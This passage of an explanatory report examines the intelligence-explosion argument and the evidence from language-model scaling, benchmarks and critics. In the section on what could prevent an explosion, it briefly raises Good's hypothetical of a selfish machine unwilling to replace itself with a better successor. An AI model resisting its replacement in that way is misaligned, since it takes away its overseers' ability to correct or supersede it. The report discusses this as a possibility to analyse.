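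Chalmers relies on an "extendible method" to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, meaning a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar drawback, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Language models have improved in these ways so far, but that doesn't guarantee that the method extends beyond the human level.

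### The premise that carries the weight

The step from slightly above human to far above is harder. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G be a system's ability, and let G′ be the highest G of any system it could create. Then for any two systems *a* and *b* in the line of descent, where *a* has the higher G, the thesis requires

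G′(*a*) / G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*)

Under the thesis, if *a* is 10% better than *b*, the best system that *a* can create must be at least 10% better than the best that *b* can create. If human ability is 1 and people can create a system with an ability of 1.1, that system can create one with an ability of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After 49 steps, ability exceeds 100 times the human level. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's own example, ability levels off at about 1.21, roughly the level that constant 10% gains reach after two steps.

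Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. He suggests that Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing could draw on the logic and electronics of the 1930s and 1940s, and equally gifted people born in the Middle Ages designed no computers. More importantly, the thesis is about designing better designers, and Turing's machine was not a better designer than Turing.

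There are also activities that can be applied to themselves without causing explosive improvement. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts a teacher's parody of Good's argument. The parody defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion", though nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns, and that AI design may differ in this respect.

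The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the example of an optimising compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler produces instructions that run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can run an optimising compiler on its own source code and get a faster compiler. But if they do it again, they get the same compiler as before, so the compiler can improve itself only once this way.

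The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the growth assumption at greatest length. He thinks its defenders have offered little evidence for a very strong claim, and he sees reasons to expect shrinking gains instead. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, a single slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and performance often rises far more slowly than the resources put into it.

The best reply is Chalmers's point that the proportionality thesis need only hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He adds that speed could partly make up for a shortfall in intelligence. A system that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were. These points leave a defender of Good with less to prove, but they don't prove the rest. Chalmers himself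 says that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

### Can a mind design a greater mind?

According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson objects that Good does not explain how an AI with ordinary intelligence would begin to improve itself. People have human-level intelligence, yet they have not designed anything smarter than themselves.

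Larson went further in a podcast interview with Moritz, *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, saying that "you either have the blueprint or you don't". He argued that a machine must already know what greater intelligence consists of to design a more intelligent machine, but "it's the dumber thing. How does it have it, right?" He asked Moritz how he would make a more intelligent copy of himself, and suggested that if Moritz knew how, he would simply become more intelligent.

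One human-level mind could not design a better AI alone, any more than one engineer could build an airliner. This is a good objection to a popular version of the argument, in which the computer needs no more human help once it reaches the human level. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a critic's retelling, presents the argument this way. Good avoids the problem by starting with a machine that surpasses everyone. A defender of the popular version could reply that a company with one human-level system could run thousands of copies.

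The blueprint objection is much less convincing, because developers don't need a blueprint of the abilities they create. Nobody at DeepMind could have written down how AlphaGo Zero evaluates a position, yet training produced a program that could beat everyone who built it. Chalmers replies similarly to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who thought that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers says that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a route quite different from human intelligence's.

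So designers can produce systems that surpass them, at least in particular fields, as Go and the recent mathematical proofs show. Larson is still correct that nobody has built a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. But every invention was something nobody had built until it was made. Larson himself says that nobody could have predicted the wheel a year in advance without inventing it. If inventions are that unpredictable, their absence so far can't show that they will never come. He eventually conceded to Moritz that ChatGPT had been a surprise and that one should "never say never".

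### Is intelligence one quantity?

Larson also asked Moritz what people mean by a "smarter" machine, and whether they just mean one with more memory. The writer Kevin Kelly raises the same issue in his first objection to superhuman AI, in an essay on his site, The Technium. He argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a single dimension, like loudness, and so imagine AI moving up a scale past the mouse and the genius. If intelligence is instead a collection of different abilities, there may be no single scale for ranking machines as more or less smart.

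The choice of scale affects the argument. Chalmers points out that if the proportionality thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic version of the first. The thesis therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

Chalmers's solution is to restate the argument without the concept of intelligence. Let G be a specific ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as programming. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as curing diseases. If G satisfies the proportionality thesis, G will explode, and H will explode with it provided that large enough increases in G bring increases in H. The connection between G and H can be indirect. For example, a system that is excellent at AI design but hopeless at medicine might still design one that is good at medicine.

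This answers Kelly on whether an explosion could happen at all, but his point about which abilities would explode is still useful. Ability at AI research might improve rapidly while other abilities lag because they have little to do with it. Designing a medical system, for example, takes patient records and trials as well as programming skill. Runaway improvement in writing and testing code would therefore fall short of superintelligence unless it spread to other abilities. Chalmers calls the degree of correlation between abilities a substantive open question, though he suspects it would be enough to make an explosion interesting.

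### Does intelligence sit in one machine?

Other critics think Good was wrong to treat intelligence as a property of a single brain or machine. Larson's book, as quoted in *Book Summary and Review III* (2023), states that everyday intelligence "calls on the entire cultural, historical, and social context" in which people act. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, used this idea to argue against an intelligence explosion. He said that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. A person who grew up without other people would achieve very little, however good their brain. Chollet argued that most human ability is stored in books, tools and institutions, and that the limits of its surroundings would soon restrict what an improved brain could do. Civilisation as a whole improves itself,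 but he thinks its progress is roughly steady because problems get harder as the resources for solving them grow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", replied to Chollet that same year. He argued that culture is necessary for human achievement, but that differences between brains still matter enormously, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn physics. Chalmers answers similar objections by saying that AI "can simply build them in", meaning that developers can give a system a body, an environment and other intelligent systems to interact with. Language models already learn a great deal of human culture from its written record, and agents can use many of the same tools as people. Chollet's objection therefore does little to show that AI can't be highly intelligent, but it is a stronger argument against such an AI improving very quickly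 on its own, because experiments and institutions may not speed up to match it.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the right design and that its AI would then improve itself, quickly leaving the rest of the world behind. With other technologies, people improve their tools but their brains stay the same. If an AI rewrites itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving," as Muehlhauser and Salamon later wrote in a passage quoted in Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*.

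Hanson thought this gave too much weight to one system. Economic growth has come mostly from a vast number of small innovations, which firms make separately and then copy, buy or adapt from each other. No firm's product has ever improved itself so quickly that it outgrew the whole economy. An advanced AI would likewise need many kinds of knowledge and would get most of them from other sources. Vinding makes a similar argument about tools, which people build and improve using an enormous collection of other tools. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued that we already use our latest technology to build the next generation, so machines improving machines would be less of a change from the past than it sounds.

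The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky can point out that one fairly simple design, trained on enough data, became good at law, programming and mathematics without separate teams of specialists building each skill. But the training took vast amounts of computing power and the writing of millions of people, as Hanson can point out, and several companies reached similar results at about the same time. No small group has pulled far ahead of the others. Hanson's argument, though, is mainly against a *local* explosion. An economy in which many AI companies improved each other's systems might still grow explosively.

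Hanson told Chalmers that Good's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is growing anyway and would eventually reach any level. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers replied that even 300 years at that rate would add only 90 points, which would produce brilliant people but fall far short of the difference between a person and a mouse. He also saw little reason to think cultural and economic growth would make up the shortfall within centuries.

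### Von Neumann's threshold

Larson also told Moritz that the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-improving machine is impossible "unless it's purely random", because a machine that planned its improved successor would already have to contain the successor's blueprint.

In the late 1940s, von Neumann was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He proposed that machines below a "critical size" can build only machines less complex than themselves, but that above it a machine can build others of equal or greater complexity, and the process "can become explosive".

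To show that this was possible, he described a machine with three parts and a tape that holds a description of those parts. The first part, the constructor, can build any machine from its description. The second, the copier, duplicates tapes without interpreting them. The third, the controller, uses the copier to duplicate the tape and the constructor to build a new machine from it, then attaches the spare copy to the new machine, which can then do the same. If a random error changes the description without damaging the three parts, the next machine inherits the change, and a useful change can make it more capable than its ancestors.

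Larson is therefore right that random changes play a part in von Neumann's account, but wrong to treat this as an obstacle. Random changes combined with a test of the results can produce designs that no one planned. The parent machine needs only a description of itself that can change, not a blueprint of its improved descendants.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that language models have a similar threshold for self-improvement. Each round can bring real gains once a system is above the threshold, but until then errors accumulate and progress stalls. They suggest that to cross it, a system needs introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults.

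The mathematical part of Zhang and colleagues' work builds on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure *f* that turns every program into some program, the theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the result of applying *f* to *e*. A program can thus act as though it had access to its own source code. The simplest case is a quine, a program whose only output is its own text. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version of itself. They prove that a self-contained program able to direct changes to every part of itself must contain both a working part and a description of that part, much like von Neumann's machine and tape. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a modification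 is an improvement.

The threshold is a conjecture, and its application to language models is an analogy. The construction assumes that the program already has one procedure for evaluating itself and another for making changes, and Kleene's theorem does not guarantee that the changes will be improvements. Self-reference is easy to achieve. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, can be a single line long, and it can reproduce itself for ever without getting better at anything. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, but they present this as a judgement about the models' design, not as a consequence of the theorem.

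A model also probably does not need to understand itself in this way. The weights and the training code are files on a company's computers. An agent can read that code, change it, train a new model and compare it with the old one, with no more insight into its own workings than a biologist has into their own neurons. Zhang and colleagues say that the description must cover whatever is being improved. If that is the language model alone, present systems fall well short of a complete description, but if it also includes the files, the people and the computers, one may already exist.

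### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Good could ignore the question because he imagined one machine designing another. In an AI company, the existing model, people, verifiers and thousands of chips together produce a new model. The old model may help to create its successor without any change to its own weights, and Chalmers's argument requires only that it help create a successor.

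But then the proportionality thesis has to be true of the whole company, since the company creates the successor. Suppose, for illustration, that half the time needed to develop a new model goes on work that AI can do, and half on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI becomes twice as fast at its half, the total time falls by a quarter, so the company becomes only a third faster. The company may also progress quickly because it has bought more chips, even if the model has contributed little. Rapid progress at an AI company is therefore poor evidence for self-improvement unless someone separates the AI's contribution from everything else.

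Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" in a broad sense that includes cases where people still do almost all the work. In that sense, the process began long ago and has not led to an intelligence explosion. Good's argument applies most directly where machines do everything, including choosing research directions and running the laboratory.

Even there, a population of AI researchers would differ from a population of human ones. Salvaggio observes that today's agents are many instances of the same trained model, so they tend to converge on the same kinds of tasks, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. A thousand copies of one researcher would work quickly but might all overlook the same idea, whereas Hanson's economy depends on firms trying different things. Developers could reduce the problem by training varied models, though Salvaggio thinks this would be very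 different from setting many agents to work on tasks that a program can grade.

### What would make an explosion impossible?

Good's argument does not show that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. One real doubt about the proportionality thesis is enough to show that an explosion is not inevitable, and Thorstad raises several. Hanson and Chollet give reasons to think that progress depends on more than the machine, and Kelly gives a reason to think that some abilities could lag behind others. Larson's argument from the lack of precedents is also enough to refute inevitability, which is mostly what he disputes in his book.

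An explosion might also fail to happen because people prevent the research or because the machines don't want to create their successors. Chalmers considers such decisions the most likely obstacle. Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Preventing the research would be difficult to keep up. When Chalmers raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

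A critic would have to establish much more to show that an explosion is impossible. It would be impossible if human intelligence were close to the highest possible level, but Chalmers thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. The laws of physics rule out infinite growth, and so a literal "singularity", but there is little reason to think that they put the limit near the human brain. Larson's blueprint argument would rule out an explosion if it worked. Diminishing returns could also rule one out, but only if the gains shrank quickly for every kind of system that people or machines might build. Thorstad's reasons make diminishing returns likely in general but don't show how steep they are for AI.

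Superintelligence would still be possible without an intelligence explosion. In the example above, ability levelled off 21% above the human starting point. If the scale measured all cognitive work and the starting point were the best human experts, a system that stalled there would still be better than anyone alive at every kind of cognitive work, though its lead over humans would be much smaller than a human's lead over a mouse. Developers might also keep improving it through ordinary research, with each advance taking at least as much effort as the last.

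## How far can scaling take language models?

An intelligence explosion needs a method that people or machines can keep extending. For language models, the most obvious way to do this is to use larger networks, more text and more computation. Researchers have measured the effects since 2020, so the evidence on scaling is much better than the evidence on most of the questions Good raised.

### Scaling laws

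In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI found that pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, text and computation. In the form now in common use, the relationship between loss and computation is

L(C) = E + k × C^(−γ)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not foresee some text, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. The constant k depends on the network design and the data, and the exponent γ determines how quickly loss approaches E. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at about 1.7 for their mix of text. Their estimates also imply a γ of about 0.15 if developers divide the computation well between a larger network and more text.

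Suppose a model has a loss of 2.1, which is 0.4 above the floor. To reach 2.0, the excess has to shrink from 0.4 to 0.3, which takes (0.4/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 7 times as much computation. The next drop of 0.1 multiplies the computation by another 15, and the one after that by about 100. Together, the three drops take about 10,000 times the original computation.

The formula describes a fixed training method, though. Better algorithms or cleaner data lower k, which has the same effect as adding computation. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with half the computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

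Developers rely on these curves to plan. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes teams that fit a curve to a series of small models and then risk a year of computing time on its extrapolation. The extrapolation predicts the loss, but not what the model will be able to do.

### How loss relates to ability

Small falls in loss add up over many tokens. A fall of 0.1 per token makes the correct text of a 100-token passage about 22,000 times more probable under the model. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as the decisive step of a proof. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found that people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, although those models were poor at nearly everything else.

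Ability can also improve sharply while loss falls slowly. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it solves the problem about 82% of the time.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the best thing to track. He thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

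The best public measurement of the connection between loss and capability is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used each model's release date and the loss of its base model to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. But among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov warns that the leading closed models may differ.

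### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but Pachocki released OpenAI's in November 2026. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

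Under a scaling law, we would expect the opposite. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so each fall is smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, such as how quickly OpenAI added computation, the quality of its methods, or the measurement.

The slow period fits what people believed at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". As Mowshowitz observes, GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

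The fast period may partly reflect catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, gains that would normally have been spread over years arrived within months. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one.

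There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the two models' losses are averaged over different tokens. Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. But Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference, at least for open models. A harder problem is that OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

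*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The wall of early 2025 was therefore not permanent. Nine months of data can't show whether OpenAI can keep up the pace of 2026.

### Scaling up reinforcement learning and answers

The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss. But they scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Developers can scale up reinforcement learning separately from pretraining by giving the model more problems and more attempts at each.

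Reinforcement learning gets less information from its computation than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning an attempt at a hard problem may run to tens of thousands of tokens and yield only a single pass or fail. The first increases in reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute, because it started as a small share. When it accounts for 1% of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%, but when it accounts for half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain from scaling up a stage that had received little compute.

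The timing supports this. Epoch AI found that on three of the four measures it examined, progress accelerated at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. The exception used WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) adds that OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which looks more like two companies adopting the same method than like one process that keeps accelerating.

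Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of several attempts. With a reliable checker, this can turn a small chance of success into a large one, as in the earlier example of 5,000 attempts at an explanation. But someone has to pay for this extra computation with every question, while a training run is paid for once. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some models is approaching that of a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the other side, arguing that if rising running costs explained the progress, the cost of running models on a set of tasks should be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

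### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to do what it could already do, scaling up this training would eventually run into the limits of the base model. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning has this limitation, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

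A made-up case with two problems shows how training could raise a model's average score on single attempts yet leave it able to solve fewer problems over many attempts. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first.

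Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. The base models could already produce nearly all the lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

Two replies followed within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts in which another model judged the reasoning correct too, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models however many attempts were allowed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts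 it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. This suggests that Yue and colleagues described a common result of short training on a narrow set of problems, not a limit on the method.

The dispute also matters less for long tasks than for short ones. If a base model gets each step of a 50-step task right 10% of the time, its chance of completing the task is one in 10^50, so no practical amount of sampling would produce a success. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model finishes about 60% of the time. One can say that the base model had the ability all along, since its chance of success was above zero, but only the trained model can do the task in practice.

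### Rising scores on the capabilities index

In Epoch AI's table of record scores, the top score rose from 147 in April 2025 (o3) to about 158.6 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro), or roughly 13 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. That is another 15 points in eight months, or about 23 a year. A single strong release can produce a jump like this, so it is weak evidence of a new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes how much such estimates depend on choices in the analysis. On Anthropic's version of the index, the estimated speedup was 1.86 times if the change was assumed to begin with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it was assumed to begin with the next model, Opus 4.6.

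A point on the index doesn't correspond to a set amount of work, so Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Why time horizons have become hard to measure

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed a more intuitive measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed human experts on mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is how long a task takes human experts when the model succeeds on 50% of attempts. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. For models released in 2025, the doubling time was about three and a half months, which *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports as about tenfold growth a year.

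The test's tasks then became too short to measure the best models precisely. METR acknowledged in February 2026 that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

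METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

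The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difficulty of multiplying the horizon by a given amount also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

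Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Part of this gap may exist because work inside a company comes with context and unstated requirements that make it harder than a test task of the same length.

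### Text, chips, money and tasks

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens of text for each weight, and training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model trained on the whole stock would therefore have 15 trillion weights and need about 3 × 10^28 operations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model of April 2026. If computation keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has for the largest models, a training run would need the whole stock a little over two years after Mythos Preview. Developers can also train on images, video, and text that models write.

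Chips and electricity allow somewhat more growth. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. That is 200 times Greenblatt's figure for Mythos Preview. With a γ of 0.15, this increase in compute would cut the excess loss by slightly more than half, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

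Money may run short sooner. The price of computation has historically fallen by around 30% a year (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). At that rate, if the computation used for training grew 4.5-fold a year for four years, a training run would become about 100 times as expensive. A $1 billion run would cost $100 billion, and after another four years it would cost $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. For now, revenue is keeping up. Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the price of computation had also just risen by 30% in four months. Computation can probably keep growing at the present rate for some years but not for decades, and after that, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms.

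Reinforcement learning faces its own shortage, of tasks that a program can grade. Mathematics and software supply many, but it is much harder to write an automatic check for a good research direction, and if the outcome takes a year to appear, so does the reward. METR's November tests included work that is hard to grade automatically. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

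### Can a model surpass the people who wrote its training text?

A base model learns to continue a text as its author would have. It therefore seems that a perfect base model would write exactly as well as people do, and that more scale could only bring models closer to that level.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in 2023, so training a model to predict human text rewards abilities that the writers never had. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists write down the result of an experiment after they have seen it, while a model has to work out the result to predict the sentence.

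A model can also surpass its teachers by cancelling out their mistakes. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model consistently chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1,500. Weak players blunder in many different ways, but they often agree on the good moves. This works only for errors that people make independently, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes will also appear in the most probable answer.

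The argument has some force against pretraining alone. Pretraining rewards a base model for matching the author it is imitating, even if it has learned enough to write better, so it will continue a clumsy essay clumsily. Reinforcement learning against an automatic check removes that restriction, as AlphaGo Zero showed. Where people have to do the grading, their judgement becomes the limit. It is a looser limit than imitation, because people can often recognise work they could not have produced, but a grader who can't follow an argument can't reliably reward it. If language models do have a human ceiling, it is most likely to be in subjects where nobody can check the answers.

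### What can trends show about superintelligence?

None of these measurements shows a ceiling so far, which is useful evidence against the view that the method has already run out. But forecasts based on the trends have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by March considered this much too low. In the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated what would happen if horizons doubled every month after Mythos Preview, a case it described as unlikely. By the end of 2026, AI would have been doing tasks that take a person more than five years, whereas the actual figure in November was about a week.

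Even a correct extrapolation would not establish whether scaling can produce superintelligence. The scaling laws relate computation to loss, and nobody knows what loss a superintelligent system would have. The capabilities index does not mark the level of the best human, and benchmarks that people write and grade may not be able to measure much beyond that level. Time horizons do allow a comparison with people, because METR defines a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. A model with a one-year horizon could complete software tasks that take an expert a year, with a 50% success rate. But this measure cannot be applied to tasks that no person can do.

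## What do critics say language models lack, and would the gaps stop them?

Rising scores will not impress someone who thinks language models lack an ability that more training of the same kind can't supply. Most of the researchers who answered a survey in early 2025 seem to have held a similar view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the results in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics, 76% doubted that "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI, according to The Decoder.

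The survey recorded opinion when the first reasoning models had only just appeared. Its question was also narrower than people often assume, since a respondent could doubt that scaling was enough and still think that one or two additions would make it enough. The gaps listed in the report included long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past episodes and an understanding of physical reality.

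### Skill on unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the system has had enough practice, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. To test for this, his ARC series uses puzzles that the test-taker should not have seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores more for using fewer actions.

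Language models did very badly on each version at first. On ARC-AGI-1, the best scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, though entrants had only a small computing budget. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two leading models on the third version. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists later scores.

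| Test | Low early score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 came in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores because the result depended on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

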